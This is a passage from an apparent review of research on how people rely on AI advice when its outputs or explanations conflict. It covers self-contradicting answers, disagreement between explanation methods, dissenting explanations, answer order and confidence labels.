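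When the AI's answer was wrong, participants followed it 69.7% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time if the explanation was consistent (p = 0.002). They followed about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation. Contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the added persuasiveness of an explanation, but participants still followed most of the wrong answers.

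None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not test whether contradictions lower reliance on wrong answers in particular or on right answers as well. People might also have doubted the wrong answers to the three questions with contradictions even if the explanations had been consistent.

In all three cases, the details were right and the conclusion was wrong. This may be because the researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given wrong answer was correct. The model had to defend a false conclusion, and sometimes used true facts to do so. A contradiction could also pair a right conclusion with a false detail. If an answer correctly denied that two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave Brazil's population as 313 million, a careful reader who divided that by the continent's population would get 73% and might switch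 to the wrong answer.

### Parts of one system that disagree

In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues tested contradictions between parts of a single system. GPT-5.1 gave one verdict on each price from the photographs, another from the specifications, and an overall verdict from both. Three independent car experts decided which prices were actually reasonable.

All 240 participants saw the AI's overall verdict. Half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, and half of each group saw explanations, making four groups of 60. Each participant judged 16 cars. The two separate verdicts agreed on eight cars and disagreed on the other eight. The overall verdict was right for six of the eight cars in each set, so participants could not use agreement between the separate verdicts to tell whether the overall verdict was more likely to be right.

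The separate verdicts helped less when they disagreed than when they agreed. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the overall verdict hides any conflict between them.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts agreed** | | |
| Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| **Parts disagreed** | | |
| Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
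| Followed wrong advice | 53.8% | 53.3% |

Seeing an AI system's parts agree made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing them disagree made almost no difference. The display's effect on the odds of following the AI was 0.59 times as large when the parts disagreed as when they agreed (p < 0.001).

Across all the cars, showing the separate verdicts made people more likely to follow correct advice (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.52) but less likely to override wrong advice (0.75, 0.57 to 0.99). These effects partly cancelled out, and the overall increase in the odds of a correct decision was not significant (1.11, 0.96 to 1.28, p = 0.074). Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.16, which was just significant on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.025).

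Visible agreement still improved accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on cars where the parts agreed, because the AI was right more often than the participants. About two-thirds of all overrides in the experiment replaced a right verdict with a wrong one, so almost anything that made people override the AI less would have helped. With a less accurate AI, the same reaction to agreement would have lowered accuracy.

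Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants took agreement as independent confirmation, although a single model had produced both verdicts. They cite research in which people treated dependent sources as independent even after learning that only independent support should count. Participants may also have followed the majority without thinking about independence. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could do so in a later one by telling some participants that the verdicts came from one model and others that they came from two.

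There are several possible reasons why visible disagreement had no effect. The display did not explain what a disagreement meant, and participants could not learn this from experience because they never found out whether they had been right. The verdicts based on photographs tended to favour the asking price, which may have made disagreement look routine. Participants may not have looked at the separate verdicts, since the researchers did not record whether they did. Because there were only two possible verdicts, one part always agreed with the overall verdict, so a disagreement may have looked like a 2–1 vote in the AI's favour. However, split votes between separate AIs made people more hesitant in Tsuchiya and Baba's study.

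Ignoring the disagreement was also the right response in this experiment, because the AI was as accurate when its parts disagreed as when they agreed. The results therefore don't show that people would miss a disagreement that did predict errors.

### Whether it helps to be able to check a contradiction

A reader can correct the answer about Brazil using its own figures. Dividing 213 million by 430 million gives about 50%, which is less than two-thirds. The reader doesn't need to know how reliable the system is or why it made the mistake.

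When an AI system gives opposite verdicts on a car's price, its explanations may not help the buyer choose between them. Suppose it judges the price "reasonable" from the photographs because the bodywork looks clean, but "overpriced" from the specifications because the mileage is high. Both explanations can be true of the same car, so neither refutes the other. To choose between the verdicts, the buyer has to know how much bodywork and mileage should each affect the price, which is the kind of knowledge they wanted the AI for.

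This could explain why contradictions reduced reliance on wrong answers in one experiment and changed nothing in the other. In a third case, the Nobel Prize passages, participants could read both answers but couldn't check either, and they became less willing to follow both right and wrong majorities. Reading a contradiction may therefore make people more cautious without helping them choose between the answers.

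The car experiment also partly tests whether being able to read the reasons for each verdict is enough to make disagreement useful, because half of the participants who saw the separate verdicts could read those reasons. Disagreement was estimated to be slightly less useful to this group, but the estimate was far too imprecise to settle the question (p = 0.28). The explanations were also poorly suited to resolving a conflict. Each covered only one part's evidence, and the researchers had barred the explanation of the overall verdict from mentioning any conflict.

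*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from experiments that planted errors in AI recommendations for everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or choosing a lock. In a pilot, only six of 21 people noticed a recommendation that broke a requirement stated in their instructions, and only one noticed a false statement that they could have detected by consulting a source. Errors were easier to catch when the evidence was close at hand. In the main experiment, with 180 people, participants who first answered the AI's questions about their preferences spent less time reviewing its recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones. They may have felt that the system understood them and so seen less need to check.

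A review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A bare disagreement can make a person sceptical, while contradictory facts can also help them check the answer. The review concludes that features that make checking easier reduce reliance on wrong answers more dependably than general warnings do. Its evidence on contradictions comes from Kim and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result.

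The Theta and car experiments may have produced different results because they made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared consistent explanations with inconsistent ones, which belonged to different questions. Mishra and colleagues compared the same cars with and without the separate verdicts. Participants who saw those verdicts followed wrong advice 75% of the time when the parts agreed and 53% when they disagreed. Taken alone, that 22-point difference would look like a strong effect of visible disagreement, and it is larger than the 14-point difference in the Theta experiment.

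But showing people that the AI's parts disagreed did not make them follow it less. They followed it just as rarely when the disagreement was hidden, perhaps because its errors on those cars were easier to spot. The rest of the gap arose because seeing the parts agree made people follow the AI more. The wrong answers with contradictory explanations may also have been easier to doubt for reasons unrelated to the contradictions.

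To rule this out, researchers could show people the same answer with and without a contradiction, using both right and wrong answers. Another group could see only a notice that the answer was inconsistent. If being able to check is what matters, the full contradiction should help people reject wrong answers and keep right ones, while the notice alone should make them reject more of both.

### What people conclude about the system

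People who see a system contradict itself often form a view of what kind of system it is. Comments from the experiments with repeated answers suggest three common views.

Some people decided that the system was incapable, either in general or at one kind of task. After seeing conflicting answers to the riddle, one participant in Swoopes and colleagues' study concluded that "it has no idea what it's talking about". Another decided that the model was poor at logic but still good at summarising information. A person who draws the broader conclusion may reject the system's right answers too. The narrower conclusion is less harmful because the person can still use the system for other tasks.

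Others saw the system as uncertain. One reader of conflicting Nobel Prize passages found it hard to be sure of the answer but thought "the reasoning behind it seemed sound". Some thought that conflicting information had confused the AI or that it had retrieved the wrong facts. Lee and colleagues point out that the contradictions actually come from random sampling. The misunderstanding could still be useful if it made people check the answer.

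A third group saw the differing answers as options. One participant who saw varied answers about the invention of the light bulb called the model "really knowledgeable", while admitting that some of the facts might be false. Another, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, trusted the system more when it gave several answers because "I can always find some information that I really approve of". Treating answers as options is reasonable for advice, where several suggestions can be good, but on a factual question it lets people pick whichever answer fits what they already believe. One reader of the Nobel Prize passages saw two conflicting answers, one of which matched their own, and took the match as a sign that they might be right.

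The same variation can also make a system seem more or less human. One participant thought a person asked the same question ten times would also vary their answers, while another dismissed the varied answers to the riddle as "word salad".

People also take consistency as a sign of reliability. One participant who saw ten matching answers about Jupiter's density thought the model might be "drawing from a reliable source", and another said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google". The Jupiter answer was right, but a model can repeat a wrong answer just as consistently, as GPT-4.1 often did in Ding's tests.

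How people interpret a contradiction within an answer may depend on whether they think the explanation shows how the system reached that answer. ChatGPT's explanations are text that supports an answer and need not describe the process that produced it, but nine of the 16 people in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study believed that they did, at least to some extent. To someone who believes this, a contradiction looks like a failure of reasoning and a reason to distrust the whole answer. A reader who understands that the explanation may not describe the process can check each statement separately, and may find that the detail is right even though the conclusion is wrong.

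A blind person who asks an AI to describe a photograph cannot check two conflicting descriptions against the picture, so the differences between them may be one of the few signs of an error. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) notes that existing displays of such differences rely on colour, placement and interactive graphics, which blind people cannot use.

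## Which explanations people need when outputs conflict

People do not want an explanation of every AI output. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care units. These clinicians saw little need to explain routine decisions, such as allocating beds, but valued explanations more when a patient's condition was complicated. The study suggests that junior staff may use explanations to learn, while senior staff look at them mainly when an output differs from what they expected or offers something new.

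The evidence for that difference is limited. Only two participants linked the need for explanations to experience, and the researchers did not observe anyone deciding whether to open one. But the difference fits a comment by an HIV care staff member who said they would read an explanation only if the AI's risk rating differed from their own. It also fits Weick's view that people start looking for an explanation when something interrupts them.

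People who disagree with an output tend to ask why the system gave this result, why it did not give theirs, and what it failed to take into account. The bone-age radiologists wondered whether their tool relied on the wrist bones. A doctor in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted to know what about a patient had made a tool "perform in such a different way to what I was thinking". Nine of the study's 14 participants wanted information beyond vital signs, such as the patient's history and other illnesses.

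For the hip patient with the surprisingly high risk score, the answers would be that she was breathing slowly, that the doctor had relied on the clean wound and the morning's blood tests, and that the tool had no access to the drug chart.

Most explanation software explains only why the system gave its result. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, point out that a list of the symptoms behind a diagnosis leaves out much of what a doctor needs to know. For example, it doesn't show whether the model learned from few patients like the one being diagnosed, or whether the nurses noticed relevant symptoms in the patient's family.

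### The disagreement problem

Even a single result can have several explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when two feature attribution methods explain the same prediction differently.

Suppose a bank computes a risk score by adding 6 points for each missed payment, 3 for each existing loan and 1 for each $1,000 the applicant wants to borrow. One applicant has missed one payment, has four existing loans and wants $20,000. The score is 6 + 12 + 20, or 38, and the bank rejects the application.

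| Input | Applicant's value | Gradient | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Existing loans | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Amount, in $1,000s | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The Gradient method measures how much the score would change if an input rose by one unit, so it ranks missed payments first and the amount last. Gradient × Input multiplies that change by the applicant's value for that input to give the points the input added to the score, and it ranks the inputs in the opposite order.

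Both methods describe the bank's formula exactly, so neither is faulty. But the Gradient method's ranking depends on the units. If the bank measured the amount in units of $10,000, one unit would add 10 points and the Gradient method would rank the amount first. Gradient × Input would still give the amount 20 points, but only by comparing this applicant with someone who wants to borrow nothing.

A loan officer who expected the bank to approve the loan would probably want to compare the applicant with a typical successful one instead. Suppose a typical successful applicant has no missed payments, has three existing loans and wants $18,000, which gives a score of 27. Of the 11 points that separate the two applicants, 6 come from the missed payment, 3 from the extra loan and 2 from the larger amount. This comparison explains why the result differed from what the officer expected, and missed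 payments again rank first.

How much two explanations disagree also depends on the measure used. Krishna and colleagues propose six measures, based partly on interviews with 25 data scientists. In the loan example, the two methods have the same top three inputs, share only one of their top two, and rank different inputs first. They also order every pair of inputs differently.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on real data and found that Gradient and Gradient × Input disagreed strongly on data about criminal defendants, as they do here. With a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants, meaning inputs ranked high by one method tended to rank low by the other. Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. On images, two methods that scored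 whole regions agreed closely (rank correlation 0.90), while two that scored individual pixels gave almost unrelated rankings (0.001).

### How practitioners choose between explanations

Of the 25 data scientists, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 said they had often found disagreements. Krishna and colleagues then showed another 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on.

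Participants strongly favoured some explanation methods over others. They chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of disagreements and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method itself, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of the reasons, participants said that SHAP and LIME, another popular method, suit data in tables.

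Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how closely each explanation matched the model's behaviour. The paper's figure of 86% for people with only arbitrary rules or no method therefore refers to 12 of these 14 participants.

Choosing the more intuitive explanation can defeat the purpose of having one. If a model relies on race, an accurate explanation will look strange to someone who assumes it relies on past crimes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates three qualities that are easy to confuse: whether an explanation reflects the model's actual computation, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them do their task. A match with intuition is evidence only that people find the explanation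 understandable. One of Krishna and colleagues' participants drew a more useful conclusion from an odd explanation, suggesting that its emphasis on age and race could be a sign of biased data.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but explanations can agree without answering the user's question. A label stating what each method compares would help a loan officer more.

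### Conflicting explanations of a correct alert

Rahman and colleagues also tested how clinicians react to conflicting explanations. The seven doctors and seven nurses looked at a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, it showed the three main factors behind the alert according to two explanation methods.

All the alerts were correct. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's standard alarm, but none of the other method's factors matched it. For the other patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

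The clinicians were not very concerned about the conflicts. Twelve said they would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient or weigh it with everything else they knew. Three pointed out that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, including a senior nurse who would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

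This makes sense if the alert is mainly meant to get someone to the bedside. A doctor who examines the hip patient will find that she is hard to wake, whether the explanation mentions her breathing or her age. But the explanation matters more if it determines what the doctor checks. Ten participants wanted explanations they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, and a misleading factor could lead them to do the wrong test first.

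Some participants were uncomfortable with extra information. Three thought ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said information out of context might be enough "to make me less certain". Twelve said they trusted a tool more when it fitted their own understanding of the patient, so some may have resolved the conflicts much as the data scientists did, by choosing the explanation that looked right.

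The study concluded that clinicians tolerate conflicting explanations if the alert is accurate, but a clinician who receives a warning eight hours ahead doesn't yet know whether it is. Conflicting explanations might help staff doubt a false alarm, or might lead them to dismiss a true one, but the scenarios included no false alarms. The study also relied on interviews of up to an hour and did not record what participants did for patients.

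### Explanations that argue against the AI

An explanation of one output usually presents only one side. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested whether people rely less on wrong advice if they also see the case for the opposite answer. They define a dissenting explanation as an explanation of a second model's prediction that disagrees with the first model's. Unlike two attributions for one prediction, it directly addresses why the answer might be different.

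Participants decided whether hotel reviews were real or invented by crowd workers. People find this hard, and the words highlighted in an explanation can support an answer but not prove it. Each participant judged 20 reviews with advice from a model that was right about 12 of them. A second model disagreed with the first on every review, so it was right about the other 8.

The 178 participants were in four groups:

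- One group saw only the first model's prediction.
- Another also saw the words that supported the prediction.
- A third saw this explanation followed by the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it.
- The last saw words for and against the prediction, all from the first model.

People who saw the dissenting explanation followed fewer wrong predictions than those who saw only the supporting explanation (p < 0.001). They also followed fewer than people who saw both sides from a single model (p = 0.009), so extra text alone did not produce the effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

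The published agreement scores allow a rough estimate of the size of the effect. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement with the model and 1 means complete agreement, participants who saw a single explanation scored 0.34. A separate group of 45 people who judged the reviews without AI scored 0.12, and participants who saw dissenting explanations scored about the same. These scores imply the following rates if accuracy was 61% in each case, as it was without AI, and the model labeled half the reviews real.

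| | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | about 73% | about 58% |
| Dissenting explanation, or no AI | about 64% | about 43% |

Reingold and colleagues rightly argue that accuracy would have fallen if dissent had only made people reject right predictions. But dissent must have made people reject more right predictions as well as more wrong ones, because if overreliance falls and accuracy stays the same, the extra errors on the 12 reviews the model got right must cancel the gains on the 8 it got wrong. The dissenting explanations seem to have returned people to roughly the decisions they would have made alone. One participant described the process as "I would consult the AI briefly, but then go with my own determination".

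Relying on their own judgement did not reduce people's accuracy here because they were about as accurate as the AI. On the full set of reviews, the first model was right 87% of the time. If dissent lowered agreement by the same amounts on that set, accuracy would fall by about 6 percentage points.

The experiment also leaves open whether the explanation mattered, because no group saw the second model's opposite prediction without the highlighted words. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with film reviews, a second opinion without an explanation was enough to make people follow the AI less. Some participants in the hotel study apparently followed whichever model had highlighted more of the text, without weighing the arguments.

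Reingold and colleagues also describe ways to produce a dissenting explanation when no existing model disagrees. For example, a developer can retrain a neural network on a single review until its answer flips. This worked within 20 rounds for roughly 80% of the test reviews and left the model about 88% accurate overall. Such methods make opposing explanations available more often, but if a developer can produce an objection to nearly any prediction, the existence of one is not evidence that the prediction is wrong. The user has to judge the objection's content.

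### Explanations with the evidence beside them

Users can judge that content more easily when they can see the underlying evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check eight factual claims with an AI that judged each one true or false. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used for each verdict without leaving the page. The AI was right on half the claims.

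All participants saw the AI's verdict on each claim and a certainty percentage, and a control group saw nothing else. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, including where the evidence conflicted with the claim. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or say they needed to do more research.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
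|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used correct or incorrect verdicts. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to help most, because these show where the evidence conflicts. Some participants liked them, but one found them "very contradictory and confused".

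Participants relied on the evidence more than on anything else, and reported using it in 68% of their decisions. Some also used it to check the explanations, and one wrote that they "could spot errors in the AI's logic". Because the documents did not name their sources, participants looked for other signs of reliability. Some trusted passages with statistics more, although unreliable sources can also contain statistics.

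Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without it. Participants could also reject a verdict by clicking "do more research", without committing to the opposite answer. Someone who did this whenever they felt unsure would have avoided accepting many wrong verdicts without identifying any errors.

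### Weick's properties applied to explanations

Kaur and colleagues argue that better explanations will never be enough, because what people understand also depends on their role, their colleagues and what they have just been doing. They derive a claim about AI explanations from each of the seven properties of sensemaking. They illustrate these claims with imagined cases but do not test them. Other studies are relevant to some of the claims.

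| Property | Claim | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | People accept explanations that support a positive view of themselves | Data scientists preferred explanations that matched their intuition, but this need not involve identity |
| Social context | The same explanation works differently in different settings | Interviews and observations in hospitals |
| Retrospect | Explanations harm understanding if they come before people have had time to think | Some novices who read the AI's diagnosis first built their view of the scan around it |
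| Enactment | The order of explanations affects understanding | Novices who saw the AI's diagnosis last ignored it more often |
| Ongoing activity | An emotional interruption changes what people understand | Only an imagined case about a police officer |
| Extracted cues | Highlighting different details leads to different understandings | Doctors considered a drug more often when an AI display mentioned it |
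| Plausibility | People with a plausible explanation do not look for an accurate one | Warren and colleagues' participants opened less evidence when they had an explanation |

Most of this evidence is indirect. The studies of novices varied the timing of the diagnosis, not of an explanation, and a change in someone's decision does not show that their understanding of the model changed. The claim about plausibility has the most direct support, but the results contradict its strongest form, since more than half of the people who had an explanation still opened every document.

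The claims about identity and interruptions would be fairly easy to test. To test the identity claim, researchers could show doctors two equally accurate explanations of a disagreement, one implying that the doctor missed something and the other that the record was incomplete. If identity matters, doctors should prefer the second.

Kaur and colleagues also propose four design ideas, borrowed from organisations such as nuclear power plants that have avoided disasters despite dangerous work:

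- "Seamful" design exposes complications, for instance by showing patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses.
- Inducing scepticism means prompting people to question an output or showing them cases where the model is unsure.
- Adversarial design has several people with different roles examine the same output, so that someone is more likely to object.
- Continuous monitoring lets staff at every level report failures and uses their knowledge to maintain the model.

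Experiments on related ideas have had mixed results. Showing people the separate verdicts behind a used-car valuation exposed a complication, but mostly made them follow the AI more. Prompts to challenge ChatGPT seldom changed people's final answers. Dissenting explanations reduced overreliance, but they came from a second model instead of a colleague with different knowledge. None of these experiments tested the organisational side of the proposals, which may matter more, since a nurse who has seen the patient can tell a doctor what both models missed.

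### When an explanation ends the search too soon

Kaur and colleagues also describe how an explanation can hide an error it should reveal. They imagine a radiologist who uses an AI to look for COVID-19 on chest X-rays, with a heat map marking the areas that most affected the AI's answer. The map highlights parts of the lungs, which seems reasonable, but also the edges of the image, where technicians place markers for left and right. The radiologist might decide that the patient had coughed and moved, and accept the result. The heat maps came from a real study in which models had learned to rely on such markers.

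Experiments support the broader worry that explanations can make people follow an AI whether or not it is right. Reingold and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers.

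Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, suggest how this happens. In their experiment, 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI, with or without explanations of its individual predictions. When explanations made the AI seem more transparent, the direct effect was that people were less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But seeing the AI as more transparent also made them think it was more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with giving up more right answers. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people corrected their own mistakes.

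The account is plausible and helps explain why studies of explanations reach different conclusions. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not people's trust or sense of responsibility. Someone who already trusted AI might both rate the system as more competent and follow more of its advice.

Explanations do not always increase overreliance. Reingold and colleagues expected the supporting explanation to increase it compared with the prediction alone, but it did not. In Warren and colleagues' study, people who received explanations opened less evidence but did not use significantly more wrong verdicts. Some may have stopped searching because they had already seen enough.

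Explanations, like contradictions, may help most when people can use them to check the answer. Reingold and colleagues contrast their hotel reviews with the maze puzzles in a 2022 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where explanations reduced overreliance. An explanation of a maze can show the route, which anyone can follow to see whether it hits a wall. Highlighted words in a hotel review don't let people check whether the review is genuine, because a real guest and a paid writer could both call a lobby "luxurious".

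Many professional decisions fall between these cases. The hip patient's doctor cannot verify a risk score from a list of factors, but they can check "breathing rate falling since midnight" at the bedside. If the rate is normal, the doctor has a reason to doubt the score. If it is low, they still have to find out why, and an explanation that also attributed the drop to a harmless cause, such as deep sleep, could stop them from looking at the drug chart.

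## How interface design changes the way people resolve conflicts

Designers decide when a person sees the AI's answer, whether it comes with a confidence score, what form the help takes, and how the screen presents a disagreement. Each choice can change how people resolve a conflict, even if the AI's answers stay the same.

### Who answers first

People who see a case together with the AI's answer may base their first interpretation of it on that answer, as some novices did with the lung scans. Asking for their own judgement before showing the AI's answer prevents this, but it also gives them an answer to defend.

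In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and marked those that scored at least 60% with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw these results from the start. The other eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise. The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer.

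| | AI shown from the start | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Right when the AI was right (clear-cut findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong (clear-cut findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Right overall | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 s | 139 s |
| X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

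Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with it slightly less often, whether it was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy was about the same. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, a high figure because most dogs had few of the 33 findings.

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgements. Even when their judgement conflicted with the AI's, they changed it only about 5% of the time. They felt that the AI slowed them down, although they took no longer than the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes mental effort, so people tend to disregard advice that arrives afterwards.

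Whether radiologists had the AI from the start or answered first also affected when they wanted a colleague's opinion. Both groups wanted one on about 1% of findings. But when radiologists saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had the AI from the start wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Answering first may make people less likely to ask for help when they disagree with the AI. The evidence is weak, though, because some radiologists never wanted a second opinion and the question was hypothetical.

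The red triangles also affected what radiologists reported. A finding got a triangle if the AI scored it at 60% or higher, although a score of 59% is almost the same evidence. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. The jump was 15 points among radiologists who answered before seeing the output. They rarely changed their answers afterward, so most of their jump must reflect differences between the findings themselves. The triangle therefore probably accounts for about 13 points of the larger jump. Moving the threshold can change diagnoses even if the AI's calculations stay the same.

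This influence was mostly limited to less serious findings. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). Radiologists may have examined the image more carefully when a mistake could endanger the animal.

Earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, one found that answering before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved predictions, another that it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and a third found no difference.

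### Advice on request or only after a conflict

An interface can also show the AI's answer only when the person asks for it or disagrees with it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested both options in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In their experiments, people living in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and could request it for the rest. They requested it 27% of the time. When the AI was right, people were slightly less accurate if they had to request its answer, because they often went without advice that would have corrected them. When it was wrong, they were somewhat more accurate if they had to request it, but the difference was not significant. People were also more likely to follow advice they had requested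 than advice that appeared automatically. They probably requested it when they were unsure, which is also when they were least able to notice that the AI was wrong.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask how similar it had rated the two faces. They asked in 20% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 12% of those where it was right, which suggests some ability to notice errors. After asking, they followed the AI less often, which made them significantly less accurate when it was right but did not significantly improve their accuracy when it was wrong.

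In the third experiment, 86 participants judged some pairs with the AI's answer on screen. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The table gives shares of all decisions.

| | AI's answer always shown | Shown only after a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Final answer wrong, AI right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Final answer wrong, AI wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |

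Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. This conclusion fits the first experiment better than the third, in which people who saw advice only after a conflict made fewer errors when the AI was right and more when it was wrong.

The extra errors came from cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake. On pairs that the AI got wrong, 26% of people's first answers were wrong too. In those cases no advice appeared, and because participants knew it appeared only after a disagreement, they could take its absence as confirmation.

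People handled the conflicts unusually well. They switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right (the RAIR) and kept their own 84% of the time when it was wrong (the RSR). The two rates add up to 1.43, so these people could often tell good advice from bad. The AI's mistakes may have been easy to spot, since most people had judged those pairs correctly before seeing its answer. They could also look at the faces again, whereas someone predicting a stranger's income has little to re-examine. However, each participant saw only about three AI errors in each condition, and none checked identities professionally.

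The veterinary radiologists revised about 5% of their conflicting judgements, while the people comparing faces revised 44%. The gap could be due to the radiologists' expertise, or to the fact that they each had 33 findings to reconsider per image, whereas the face-matching display interrupted people with one specific conflict.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help settle a conflict if it is calibrated, meaning that answers scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Suppose tool A says yes with 90% confidence and tool B says no with 60%. If both scores are calibrated, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and the tools' errors are independent, the odds that the answer is yes are 0.9/0.1 × 0.4/0.6, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. But if tool A is overconfident and its "90%" answers are right only 60% of the time, the odds are even and the user should look for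 other evidence.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, examines how people respond to helpful and misleading confidence labels. For each of 20 logic puzzles, 184 people gave an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI that labelled its confidence high, medium or low, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It was misleading on seven, and the AI expressed medium confidence on the other five.

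Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with a helpful label and by 2 points on those with a misleading one. People whose first answer was wrong accepted correct advice more often than they rejected it when the AI seemed confident, but rejected it more often than they accepted it when the AI seemed unsure. People whose first answer was right were more likely to give it up when the AI was confidently wrong.

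The researchers call the helpful labels "calibrated", but calibration describes a system's record over many answers. A well-calibrated system will sometimes be right with low confidence and wrong with high confidence. The experiment therefore shows how strongly people respond to labels, but not how much a calibrated system would help them. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap.

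People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly used an AI's stated confidence alone to predict whether it was right. They adjusted both how much they trusted the AI in general and how much weight they gave to differences in its confidence. To do this outside an experiment, people would need to find out which of the AI's answers were right.

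How people resolve a conflict also depends on their confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each one-point rise in initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. Resisting the AI when confident is sensible if confident people are usually right. In the same experiment, however, explanations raised people's confidence without making them more accurate than they were when shown only the AI's prediction. The published statistics imply that only about 27 people took part.

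Displaying the AI's confidence can also change people's confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes how people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's. Suppose the AI is 85% confident on average. A person who feels 70% sure but is right only 60% of the time would become more overconfident by moving closer to 85%. Someone who feels 70% sure but is right 80% of the time would benefit from the same shift. The same display may therefore help one person judge when to defer to the AI but mislead another.

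Confidence scores are quick to read. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six aids for choosing meals for people with diabetes, with 18 participants using each. Accuracy rose significantly among participants who saw confidence levels, but not among those who answered reflective questions from the AI or those who gave it feedback. However, a significant gain in one small group and no significant gain in another does not establish that the first aid was better.

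An AI's confidence may matter less when people have other evidence to consider. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of teams answering questions, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

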